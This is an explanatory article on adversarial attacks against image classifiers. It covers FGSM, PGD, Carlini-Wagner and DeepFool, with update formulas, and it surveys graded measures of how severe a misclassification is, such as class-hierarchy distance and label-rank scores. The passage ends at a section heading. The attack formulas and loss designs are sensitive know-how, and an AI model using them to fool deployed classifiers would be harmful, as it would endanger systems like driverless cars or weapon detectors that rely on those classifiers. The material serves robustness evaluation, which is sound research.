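# How severe is a misclassification caused by an adversarial attack? Graded measures beyond success rates

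## What is an adversarial attack on a classifier, and how is its success usually scored?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Given a photograph, an image classifier might output "beagle" or "school bus". An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the input that makes the classifier output a wrong label, while a person still sees a beagle. Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in neural networks in 2013. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes one of Szegedy and colleagues' examples, in which a network labelled a picture of a vehicle an ostrich after a change no person could see. It also gives the usual reason for concern, which is that a driverless car might misread an altered stop sign and drive on.

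Researchers mostly score attacks by counting how many labels changed, how many became the label the attacker wanted, or how many stayed correct. In such a count, a beagle labelled as a basset hound matters as much as a beagle labelled as a school bus. Graded measures also score the severity of the error, meaning how far the wrong label is from the correct one. They use the same classifiers and attacks, and often the same test images.

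### From pixels to a label

An image enters a neural network as a long list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour. The Inception v3 network that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, attacked takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, which makes 268,203 numbers. Layer after layer transforms this list, and the last layer but one usually produces a much shorter list, the features $h$. The final layer turns the features into one score per class, called a logit. For this it holds one vector of weights $w_k$ for each class $k$ (the class template), plus a constant $b_k$:

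$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier has only three classes and gives an image the logits 4 for beagle, 2 for basset and 1 for school bus. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, here beagle. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so an attacker can change the label only by making another class's logit larger than beagle's.

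Training adjusts the network's weights, over many images with known labels, to lower the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The training algorithm uses the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. Most attacks also use the gradient of the loss, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels to increase the loss.

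### Size limits and goals

The perturbation is the change that the attacker adds to the image. Researchers usually cap its size at some limit $\epsilon$ to keep it inconspicuous. Carlini and Wagner list three common measures of that size. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, the $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, and $L_0$ is the number of pixels changed. They concede that none of these matches human perception perfectly.

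In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that a change too faint to see can alter a classifier's label because the classifier has so many inputs. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $m$. If an attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. This increase can be large even when $\epsilon$ is tiny, because $n$ runs to hundreds of thousands. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. In their best-known example, a perturbation no larger than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record changed the label that the GoogLeNet network gave to an image.

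Whether an attack counts as a success depends on the attacker's goal. In 2015, Papernot and colleagues drew up an early taxonomy of four goals. An attacker may want only to lower the classifier's confidence in its label, or may want any wrong label, which makes the attack untargeted. The other two goals both aim at one chosen wrong label, the target label. In one, the attacker must start from a given image, and in the other, the attacker may build the input from nothing, for example out of noise. Work on severity concerns attacks that start from a given image, so only the first three goals matter in practice.

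A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one because it has to raise one particular class above all the others, whereas an untargeted attack only has to lower the original class until any other overtakes it. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2018) showed that the difficulty can also depend on which class is chosen. The one-step method described below turned an image of a handwritten 1 into an 8 with a perturbation limit of 0.1, into a 7 with 0.15, and into a 2 or a 3 with 0.3. No limit up to 0.4 produced a 0, 4, 5, 6 or 9.

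### The attacks and where they stop

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step. With $J$ for the loss, $x$ for the image and $y$ for its correct label, the attacked image is

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The attack moves every pixel value up or down by the full limit, in whichever direction raises the loss. A targeted attack instead uses the loss for the target label and subtracts the step. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) reserves the name FGM for the version with an $L_2$ limit, but some papers use FGM and FGSM for the same attack.

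Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times at a smaller size. Whenever a step leaves the permitted region, PGD moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start PGD from random points close to the original image. The momentum iterative method (MIM), by Dong and colleagues, also takes many small steps, but each one follows a running sum of the current and earlier gradients. This steadies the direction and helps the attack fool networks the attacker has never seen. Images that Dong and colleagues made with Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 in 48.8% of cases with momentum and 22.8% without.

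These methods all need gradients, but SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), used in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018), does not. It makes two versions of the image, one with a small random pattern added and one with the same pattern subtracted, and compares the classifier's outputs. It uses many such pairs to estimate which direction to change the image in.

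FGSM, PGD, MIM and SPSA all look for the most damaging image within the limit and don't favor smaller changes. FGSM always changes the image as much as the limit allows. In their standard form, the other three run for a fixed number of steps and keep pushing after the label has changed, though individual pixels may end up short of the limit. MIM, for example, divides $\epsilon$ equally among its steps, so a pixel reaches the full limit only if every step moves it in the same direction. Implementations vary, however. Wei and colleagues describe multi-step attacks that stop as soon as the classifier errs, a rule that makes PGD behave quite differently.

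The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) and DeepFool instead look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. CW minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that applies while any other class scores higher than the target label. The parameter $\kappa$ can require a margin beyond the boundary between classes, but Carlini and Wagner set it to zero, so the attack gains nothing by going further once the target label ties for the highest score. The perturbation has no fixed cap, and Dong and colleagues point out that it may therefore exceed a limit that the other attacks respect.

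DeepFool treats the boundaries around the image as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label flips. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, then lengthen the resulting perturbation by 2% to make sure that it crosses the boundary. On GoogLeNet, the average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's own length, against 4.7% for FGSM at the smallest limit that fooled the network on 90% of images. DeepFool is untargeted only (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016, *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*). Because it stops once the label flips, it ends up in whichever wrong class lies just across the nearest boundary, so the stopping rule affects how severe the misclassification is.

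Universal perturbations combine the two approaches. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) build a single perturbation that works on most images. They go through a set of images, add to the perturbation the smallest change that takes each image over a decision boundary, and trim the total whenever it exceeds the size limit. For each of six networks, a perturbation limited to 10 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255 changed the label on 78% to 94% of images not used to build it.

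### The usual test images

Most of the work on severity uses classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 classes. The classes include animals, vehicles, tools and food, and about 12% are dogs, mostly single breeds. A classifier trained on ImageNet therefore has to distinguish between similar classes, such as Norfolk terrier and Norwich terrier, as well as very different ones, such as Norfolk terrier and volcano.

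Researchers often test attacks on images from a contest held at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the organisers collected pictures that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with a classifier trained on ImageNet, and checked the labels by hand. They gave entrants 1,000 images for development (the DEV set) and kept another 5,000 secret for final scoring. Because a classifier proposed the labels, the set probably favours pictures that are easy for classifiers. The DEV set also averages only about one image for each of the 1,000 classes, too few to say much about any single class. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing attacks on human viewers, rejected the competition images partly because some have watermarks or look edited, though it acknowledged that they are the most widely used in the field.

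### Three ways of counting

Each image in an attack experiment has up to four labels. The ground-truth label is the correct class. The pre-attack label is what the classifier predicts for the clean image, the post-attack label is what it predicts after the perturbation, and a targeted attack adds the target label. For $N$ images, with $\mathbb{1}$ standing for 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not, the three common scores are

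$$\mathrm{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\text{post}_i \neq \text{pre}_i)$$

$$\mathrm{TSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\text{post}_i = \text{target}_i)$$

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\text{post}_i = \text{truth}_i)$$

FR is the fooling rate and TSR is the targeted success rate. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used this form of FR for universal perturbations, and *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (Filus and Cruz-Duarte, 2025) uses both FR and TSR. Its printed formula for TSR has "≠" where its definition in words requires "=". Other papers report a "success rate". In Wei and colleagues' version, an untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the label, and a targeted attack succeeds if it produces the target label.

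The three scores compare the post-attack label with different things. FR compares it with the pre-attack label, whether or not that label was correct, and robust accuracy compares it with the ground truth. Ten invented images, all attacked with "school bus" as the target label, illustrate how this difference affects the scores.

| Ground truth | Pre-attack | Post-attack | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
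| tabby cat | tabby cat | tabby cat | robust accuracy |
| goldfish | goldfish | goldfish | robust accuracy |
| beagle | beagle | school bus | FR, TSR |
| teapot | teapot | school bus | FR, TSR |
| banana | banana | school bus | FR, TSR |
| golden retriever | golden retriever | Labrador retriever | FR |
| acoustic guitar | acoustic guitar | electric guitar | FR |
| Norwich terrier | Norfolk terrier | Norfolk terrier | none |
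| minibus | school bus | school bus | TSR |
| Siberian husky | malamute | Siberian husky | FR, robust accuracy |

FR is 6/10, TSR 4/10 and robust accuracy 3/10. Before the attack, the classifier labeled seven of the ten images correctly. The three it got wrong, shown in the last three rows, complicate the scores. The terrier was wrong both before and after the attack, so it does not count toward FR. The minibus already had the target label, so it counts toward TSR even though the attack did not change its label. The attack corrected the husky's label, which raises both FR and robust accuracy. If the classifier gets every clean image right, these cases disappear and FR equals one minus robust accuracy. Many experimenters therefore keep only images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. Otherwise, as Carlini and Wagner observe, if success is defined only by the ground truth,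 an attack on a classifier with 80% accuracy can succeed on a fifth of the images without changing them.

FR and TSR can also differ widely in real experiments. Filus and Cruz-Duarte attacked the network ResNet50V2 with FGM, choosing target labels remote in meaning from the correct class. FR was 0.92 and TSR at most 0.02, so the attack changed nearly every label but almost never to the intended one. With CW on the same network, the two rates never differed by more than 0.01, which is consistent with an attack that changes an image only enough to reach the target label and, when it fails, tends to leave the label unchanged. In a few CW runs, TSR was slightly higher than FR, which the definitions allow only when some images already had the target label before the attack, as the minibus did.

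Another weakness of robust accuracy is that it depends on the attack used to measure it. Ideally it would give the share of images that are classified correctly under every permitted perturbation, but nobody can try them all. An image that survives the attacks tried might still be misclassified under a better one, so the measured figure is only an upper bound. Uesato and colleagues showed in 2018 how loose this bound can be. One defence, which cleaned up images before classifying them, had kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation on ImageNet, but stronger attacks within the same size limit reduced this to 0%. A network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on attacked images held up far better, keeping just under 47% accuracy on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset.

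## What do success rates fail to show?

A stronger attack gives a more reliable figure for robust accuracy, but that figure is still a count that doesn't show which wrong label each image received. FR and TSR also omit this information, in different ways. Such counts are still used, for example in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026).

### Any wrong label counts the same

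Each misclassified image raises the fooling rate (FR) by the same amount, whatever the new label is. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (Mopuri, Shaj and Babu, 2020) illustrates this with a photograph of a mixing bowl, attacked in seven ways. GoogLeNet labelled the bowl "eggnog", a drink that usually appears in a bowl, after DeepFool, and "viaduct" after another attack. *Evaluation of Neural Networks defenses and attacks using NDCG and reciprocal rank* (Brama, Dery and Grinshpoun, 2022) gives a similar example, in which the label of a toy poodle changed to "miniature poodle" under FGSM and to "snowmobile" under a targeted CW attack.

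Brama and colleagues also describe a security system that detects weapons in images, and an attacker who disguises weapons as animals. If a defence partly undoes the attack, so that the system mistakes one kind of weapon for another, it still flags a threat. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a failure, just as if the system had classified the weapon as an animal.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) remarked in a footnote to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not be a meaningful error on ImageNet. They therefore ran targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with target labels chosen at random. A random target is usually unrelated to the correct class, so reaching it is usually a serious error. But the success rate then counts only images classified as the target and leaves out all other errors, however serious.

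### A miss can still do damage

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label 100 images of beagles as school buses. If one attack changes no labels and another changes every label to fire engine, both have a TSR of zero. Filus and Cruz-Duarte got a similar result when they ran the CW and FGM attacks on a second network, EfficientNetV2-B0. With one set of remote targets, both attacks had a TSR of 0.01, but CW changed 1% of the labels and FGM changed 88%.

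Reporting FR next to TSR separates these two attacks, but it doesn't show which classes the model assigned to the images that missed the target. In the FGM run, nearly all the images missed, and the model could have labeled them fire engines or basset hounds.

Mopuri and colleagues suggest also counting a targeted attack as a success if the post-attack label is similar to the target label. (Their printed formula counts dissimilar labels instead, the reverse of what they describe.) The fire engines would then count as successes. However, the relaxed score measures closeness to the target, not distance from the truth. If the attacker's target for a beagle is "basset", a perfect score means only that the model mistakes beagles for another breed of dog.

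### Where attacked images end up

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, examined which wrong labels networks assign to adversarial examples. They took seven networks, from the older AlexNet to two vision transformers, and kept only the 19,025 ImageNet validation images that all seven classified correctly. They used PGD and CW to build each adversarial example on one network, then tested it on the others. An example transfers if one of those other networks also misclassifies it. To obtain many transfers, they set a generous limit for PGD, letting it change pixel values by up to 38 on the 0-to-255 scale. They collected 289,244 transferred examples, 60% of them from PGD.

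In 71.1% of these cases, the wrong label was already among the network's top five for the clean image. The correct class ranked first, so the network gave each of those images one of four wrong classes out of a possible 999. In 59.6% of cases, the wrong label was in the top three, which leaves two wrong classes.

Ozbulak and colleagues also used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree from general to specific, to check whether misclassified images stayed within the same broader group. As a baseline, the last column below gives the chance that a random wrong label would stay in the group.

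| Group of the clean image | Classes in group | Stayed in group | Random wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Motor vehicles | 22 | 47.2% | 2.1% |
| Musical instruments | 26 | 38.6% | 2.5% |
| Aircraft | 4 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Misclassified animal images mostly receive the label of another animal in the same category, while images of manufactured objects stay within their category much less often. For mechanisms, the rate is barely above chance, probably because WordNet groups them by function and they don't look alike. Canines also have a large influence on the overall result, since they make up 13% of the clean images but 18% of the transferred examples.

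The 71% figure probably doesn't carry over to every kind of attack. Ozbulak and colleagues ran each attack only until the image became an adversarial example or the steps ran out, which favours labels just across a boundary. The attacker also had no gradients from the network that made the final error. An attack that uses that network's gradients and continues for a fixed number of steps, even after the label changes, might well move images farther past the boundary.

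Most errors that networks make without an attack seem to stay within a broad group of classes. In *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022), a network that sorted ImageNet pictures into ten broad groups was right 96.5% of the time, while one that sorted them into 253 narrower classes was right 71.2% of the time. This evidence is indirect because the two networks learned different tasks.

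*Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Virmaux and colleagues, 2021) compares a standard network's ordinary errors with its errors under untargeted PGD, using small images. On CIFAR-10, whose classes divide into animals and vehicles, 84% of ordinary errors confused two classes in the same group, against 80% of errors under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 groups, the figures were 34% and 37%. On both datasets, errors crossed from one group to another about as often under attack as without it.

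Ma and colleagues conclude that untargeted PGD is no better at causing errors between groups than no attack at all. This holds for the share of errors that are between groups, but not for their number. If a network misclassifies 5% of clean images and all attacked ones, the CIFAR-10 percentages imply that errors between groups rise from under 1% of images to 20%. A severity score averaged only over errors would miss this increase, so it should be reported with the error rate.

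### Is a plausible confusion a successful attack?

Ozbulak and colleagues ask how an adversarial success differs from a plausible misclassification, and whether mistaking one brown dog for another should count as much as misreading a road sign. They give no final answer, but they describe many of their transfers as plausible misclassifications and want evaluations to account for the class hierarchy.

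There is a reason to keep calling these attacks successful. By the study's design, every network had classified every clean image correctly, so the perturbation caused the error, however plausible the error was. Excluding these cases would hide that the attacker had any control over the output. It seems better to count them as successes with low severity.

A label's place in the network's top five is also an unreliable sign that the confusion is plausible. For Brama and colleagues' picture of a toy poodle, the network's top five classes were three sizes of poodle, a cocker spaniel and a seat belt. An attack that changed the label to "seat belt" would count towards a figure like the 71%. In another of their examples, an attack changed "harvester" to "hay". The words are far apart in meaning, but the picture does show hay, so the new label is arguably not wrong.

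### The case for counting

Mopuri and colleagues object to relying on the fooling rate (FR) alone, but they concede that all label changes should count equally when the question is robustness itself. For example, some defences come with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label of a given image. If a perturbation below that size changes the label from beagle to basset, the proof is wrong, just as it would be if the label changed to bus.

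A proof can have a narrower aim, however. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, start from a method in which a classifier labels many copies of an image, each with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the most frequent label wins. Let $p_A$ be the share of copies that get the winning label and $p_B$ the share for the runner-up. If the winner is correct, no perturbation with an $L_2$ norm below

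$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right]$$

can change it, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. Xin and colleagues let the user list which errors are costly, and they replace $p_B$ with the largest share that any costly class receives. This share can't exceed the runner-up's, so the guaranteed radius never shrinks.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5, "beagle" wins 70% of the noisy copies, "basset" gets 25% and no vehicle gets more than 1%. The ordinary guarantee holds within a radius of 0.30. If only vehicle labels count as serious errors, the guarantee against them holds within a radius of at least 0.71. Xin and colleagues motivate the idea with tumours, where mistaking a malignant one for benign is much worse than the reverse. With only those two classes, the radius for a malignant image doesn't grow, because "benign" is the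 only wrong label and so is already the runner-up. The narrower guarantee is still a yes-or-no statement, and the right way to test it is to count serious errors.

Success rates can also be enough when an attacker has one precise aim. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of malware detection, where defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. A graded score would then add nothing to the targeted success rate (TSR) for that pair of classes.

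In many systems, a misclassification can do harm even if it isn't the one the attacker wanted. A car that misreads a stop sign may drive on whether or not it mistakes it for the sign the attacker chose. Defenders also may not know which error the attacker is aiming for. Athalye and colleagues similarly consider targeted success the more meaningful test of an attack on ImageNet, but robustness against untargeted attacks the harder thing for a defender to show.

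Counts also have a practical advantage, because they need no scale of distance between classes. Two laboratories that count label changes on the same images will agree. If they measure severity instead, they may disagree because they use different scales, and either could pick the scale that makes its own method look best. Fixing the scale before the experiment reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because someone still has to choose the scale.

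Counts still depend partly on such choices. They treat every wrong class as equally far from the correct one, and the class list determines which predictions are wrong. If ImageNet had one class for all its canines, 84.6% of the transferred attacks on canines would not count as errors. FR also depends on how the experimenter measures and limits the perturbation, which requires choosing a distance between images.

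Ma and colleagues propose a compromise that counts only errors that cross from one broad group to another, such as a pedestrian taken for a car, and ignores errors within a group, such as a car taken for a bus. Their attack tries each label outside the correct group in turn until one works. The measure is still a simple count and requires only a grouping of the classes, but it treats a wrong label just outside the correct group the same as one far from it.

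A binary score is still right for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a proof holds, whether a malicious file got past the filter, or whether anybody has broken a defence within the limits its designers stated. A binary score is also better for checking that an attack works properly. Carlini and colleagues advise experimenters to confirm that the success rate rises with the size limit and eventually reaches 100%, and that attacks without gradients succeed less often than attacks with them. Severity can't be used for these checks, because an attack that succeeds more often doesn't necessarily cause worse errors.

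Measuring severity is useful when several attacks succeed about equally often, or when somebody has to estimate the damage. A single overall success rate can also hide a strength of the defence. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) breaks down attack success on CIFAR-10 by correct class and wrong class. On networks trained to resist attacks, the success rate for making the network confuse vehicles with animals could drop almost to zero, while classes within the same group were easier to confuse.

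### Other graded measures

For a given scale, severity depends only on the ground-truth label and the post-attack label. Papers on attacks often report other graded quantities, but these do not measure severity.

Carlini and colleagues describe two ways to report perturbation size. One is the average or median of the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and the other is a curve of success rate against the size limit. Some papers also estimate how visible the change is. *DASH* (2025) lists several such estimates beside the success rate, and they can rank attacks differently. Two attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, Sign Flip and Rays, both succeeded about 95% of the time. Sign Flip changed the images less than Rays according to LPIPS (0.0025 against 0.0109), which compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images. It changed them more according to FID (58 against 30), which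 compares whole collections of images.

A small perturbation can cause a more severe error than a large one, which may only make the classifier mistake one dog breed for another. Size and severity may still be related, since a larger perturbation limit can let an attack reach more distant classes, as it did for the handwritten digits that Wei and colleagues attacked. A fair comparison of severity therefore keeps the size of the perturbation roughly constant.

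Confidence is the probability that the model gives to its predicted label. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) reports the average confidence in the wrong label over successful attacks, separately from the success rate. Labelling a toy poodle as a miniature poodle is a mild error even at 99% confidence, and labelling it as a snowmobile is a severe error even at 30%. Confidence matters most in systems that don't act on uncertain predictions, because such a system might discard the snowmobile label.

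The number of queries is the number of times an attacker without access to the network's weights has to run it. Carlini and colleagues cite the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label. Its perturbations are often as small as those of the best attacks with full access, but it needs many more queries to find them. A company that limits how often each customer can use its classifier will want to know this number. However, it measures the attacker's effort rather than the severity of the error, and an attacker may use a million queries just to get a beagle classified as a basset.

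## How far does an attack push the correct label down the model's own ranking?

An ImageNet classifier gives every image 1,000 scores, one for each class, and success rates use only the highest. If researchers sort the classes by score before and after an attack, they can see whether the correct class fell to second place or to last, and whether the new label was already a close runner-up. These ranks come from the model's output, so researchers don't have to choose a way to measure distance between classes.

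Suppose a classifier has six classes, and three attacks each change its label for the same photograph of a beagle. The table gives invented probabilities in percent.

| Class | Clean image | Swap attack | Bury attack | Bus attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beagle | 60 | 42 | 1 | 25 |
| basset | 24 | 44 | 50 | 10 |
| Labrador retriever | 9 | 8 | 25 | 4 |
| tabby cat | 4 | 3 | 14 | 2 |
| fire engine | 2 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
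| school bus | 1 | 1 | 3 | 58 |

All three attacks count equally toward the fooling rate. The Swap attack stops just across the nearest boundary, so beagle and basset trade places in the model's ranking. The Bury attack also produces the label "basset" but removes nearly all of beagle's probability. The Bus attack changes the label to "school bus" and leaves beagle second.

### The old label's new rank and the new label's old rank

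Ganeshan, Vivek B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, proposed two ranks that separate these cases, counting from 1 for the label with the highest score. Old Label's New Rank (OLNR) is the rank of the pre-attack label after the attack, and New Label's Old Rank (NLOR) is the rank of the post-attack label before it. The Swap attack has an OLNR of 2 and an NLOR of 2, the Bury attack has 6 and 2, and the Bus attack has 2 and 6. Ganeshan and colleagues consider an attack strong if both numbers are large, and none of these three attacks meets that criterion.

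They compared four real attacks on the 5,000 final-round images from the NIPS 2017 competition, with a perturbation limit of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale and five steps each. Three were versions of PGD with different goals. The fourth was their own feature disruptive attack (FDA), which ignores the class scores. Inside each layer of the network, FDA weakens the activations that are above average and strengthens those below. These are the results for the network ResNet-152:

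| Attack | Fooling rate | Mean NLOR | Mean OLNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, lowering the predicted class | 99.5% | 21 | 247 |
| PGD, raising the closest rival above it | 99.6% | 5 | 22 |
| PGD, raising the least likely class | 88.2% | 594 | 90 |
| FDA | 97.7% | 413 | 380 |

The top two rows have almost the same fooling rate, but one attack pushed the old label about eleven times as far down as the other. PGD aimed at the least likely class had roughly the same effect as the Bus attack: the new label had ranked low before the attack, and the old label stayed fairly high after it. PGD's target was always the class at rank 1,000, so a mean NLOR of 594 implies that many images ended up in a different wrong class. For comparison, a wrong label picked at random would have a mean old rank of 501.

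Fooling rate and rank can also put attacks in opposite orders. On a network trained to resist attacks, with a limit of 8, PGD against the predicted class fooled 85% of images and FDA fooled 80%, but mean NLOR was 22 for PGD and 119 for FDA.

Both ranks are averages over misclassified images only. On the same resistant network, PGD aimed at the least likely class fooled 51% of images, with a mean OLNR of 15. Including the other images, each at rank 1, would lower the mean to about 8.

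### Fooling rate at rank K

Mopuri and colleagues turned the old label's new rank into a family of success rates. Let $r_i$ be the rank of image $i$'s pre-attack label after the attack. The fooling rate at rank $K$ is the share of images for which that label has fallen below the top $K$:

$$\mathrm{FR@}K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(r_i > K)$$

With $K=1$ this is the ordinary fooling rate. The Swap and Bus attacks succeed only at $K=1$, while the Bury attack succeeds at every $K$ up to 5. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) had earlier defined a fooling rate relative to any accuracy measure, and Ganeshan and colleagues had plotted that rate for top-$k$ accuracy, which gives the same curve.

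The area under the FR@K curve summarizes it in one number. For a single image, FR@K is 1 when $K < r$ and 0 otherwise, so its sum over $K = 1, \dots, C-1$, where $C$ is the number of classes, is $r-1$. Dividing by $C-1$ gives an area of 0.2 for the Swap and Bus attacks and 1 for the Bury attack. The area is therefore the average rank rescaled to run from 0 to 1, provided it is computed over every $K$. Mopuri and colleagues computed FR@K at only seven values of $K$, from 1 to 100, so their areas don't distinguish a label at rank 101 from one at rank 1,000.

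The experiment used seven attacks on 10,000 ImageNet validation images that the networks had classified correctly. Most of the attacks limited the perturbation to 10 on the pixel scale, but DeepFool and CW had no such limit.

| Attack | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Repeated FGSM towards the least likely class | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
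| FGSM | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Universal perturbation, built without images | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Universal perturbation, built from images | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| DeepFool and CW (same areas for both) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

DeepFool did not push the original label below rank 3 on any of the 10,000 images, and in almost all cases it swapped the top two classes. This happens because DeepFool stops just past the nearest decision boundary, where the original class is still a close second.

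The CW result needs more caution. Mopuri and colleagues used a variant meant to make the original label as unlikely as possible, with settings that kept its average perturbation comparable to those of the other attacks. It behaved like DeepFool. When they raised the learning rate, which controls how far the attack moves at each step, CW did better on all their measures, though rates above 0.1 badly distorted the images. The figure of 0.02 therefore applies to one configuration of CW and is weak evidence of what the method can do.

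An area also mixes how often an attack works with how far it pushes the label. An attack that fooled the model on half the images and sent their correct labels to last place would score about 0.5. So would one that fooled it on every image and sent the labels to around rank 50, if the curve runs evenly to 100. The low figures for universal perturbations could therefore reflect fewer successes or smaller drops in rank. Mopuri and colleagues also suggest that the correct label drops less in more advanced networks, and the FGSM row mostly fits that. The PGD row gives little support, since GoogLeNet did worse than the older CaffeNet and ResNet-152 did slightly worse than VGG-19.

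### Interest class rank

Researchers can also report the average rank directly. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) calls it the interest class rank (ICR). In an untargeted attack, the class of interest is the ground-truth label, and a higher rank number means a stronger attack. In a targeted attack, it is the target label, and the best possible value for the attacker is 1. For the beagle, the untargeted ICR is 2 for the Swap attack, 6 for the Bury attack and 2 for the Bus attack. If the target is "school bus", the ICRs are 6, 5 and 1, respectively.

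ICR differs from OLNR when the classifier was wrong about the clean image, because ICR follows the correct class and OLNR follows the class that the model predicted. An ICR also settles whether the attack succeeds at any chosen $k$. An untargeted attack with an ICR of 20 succeeds at $k=10$ and fails at $k=30$. (At one point the paper defines success as a rank "larger than or equal to" $k$, which would make every attack succeed at $k=1$, but its worked example uses the strict version.)

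Zhang and colleagues tested five attacks on ResNet-50 with 1,000 competition images, using 20 steps and a perturbation limit of 16. Each attack made the model misclassify at least 99% of the images.

| What the attack optimises | Mean ICR | Mean NLOR |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, the usual training loss | 753 | 160 |
| Margin over the closest rival, as in CW | 391 | 21 |
| The least likely class | 491 | 889 |
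| Disruption of features (FDA) | 620 | 517 |
| Relative cross-entropy | 1,000 | 571 |

Relative cross-entropy is their own loss, and it put the correct class in last place on every image. It takes the cross-entropy for the correct class $y$ and subtracts the average cross-entropy over all classes. The softmax terms cancel, leaving

$$L = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} z_k - z_y$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. To increase $L$, an attack has to lower the correct class's logit relative to the average. Ordinary cross-entropy also lowers the correct logit, but it raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. For the clean beagle image, basset would get 60% of that upward push and school bus 2.5%. Relative cross-entropy would give each of the five wrong classes 20%, so it doesn't favour the nearest boundary. This describes the pressure on the logits. The attacker can only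 change pixels, and the network determines which changes to the logits are possible.

Attacks that push the correct label further down the ranking also seem to do so on networks the attacker has not seen. Zhang and colleagues made adversarial images on ResNet-50, using momentum and two other techniques that help attacks transfer, and tested them on DenseNet-121. The CW margin loss fooled DenseNet-121 on 98.1% of the images, with a mean ICR of 78. Cross-entropy fooled it on 99.3%, with a mean ICR of 221, and relative cross-entropy on 99.2%, with a mean ICR of 483.

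A deeply demoted label is also harder to restore with random noise. When Zhang and colleagues added noise to the attacked images, ICR on ResNet-50 itself fell from 1,000 to 201 for relative cross-entropy, from 753 to 71 for cross-entropy, and from 390 to 33 for the CW margin. The noise undid much of the demotion for all three attacks but didn't change their order.

For targeted attacks, ICR is useful when nearly every attempt fails. When images made with a plain iterative FGSM attack on ResNet-50 were transferred to VGG16, VGG16 predicted the target class for 0.3% of them with cross-entropy loss and 2.4% with relative cross-entropy loss. The target's mean rank was 355 with cross-entropy and 209 with relative cross-entropy, a clearer difference than the one between the success rates.

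### Measures from search engines

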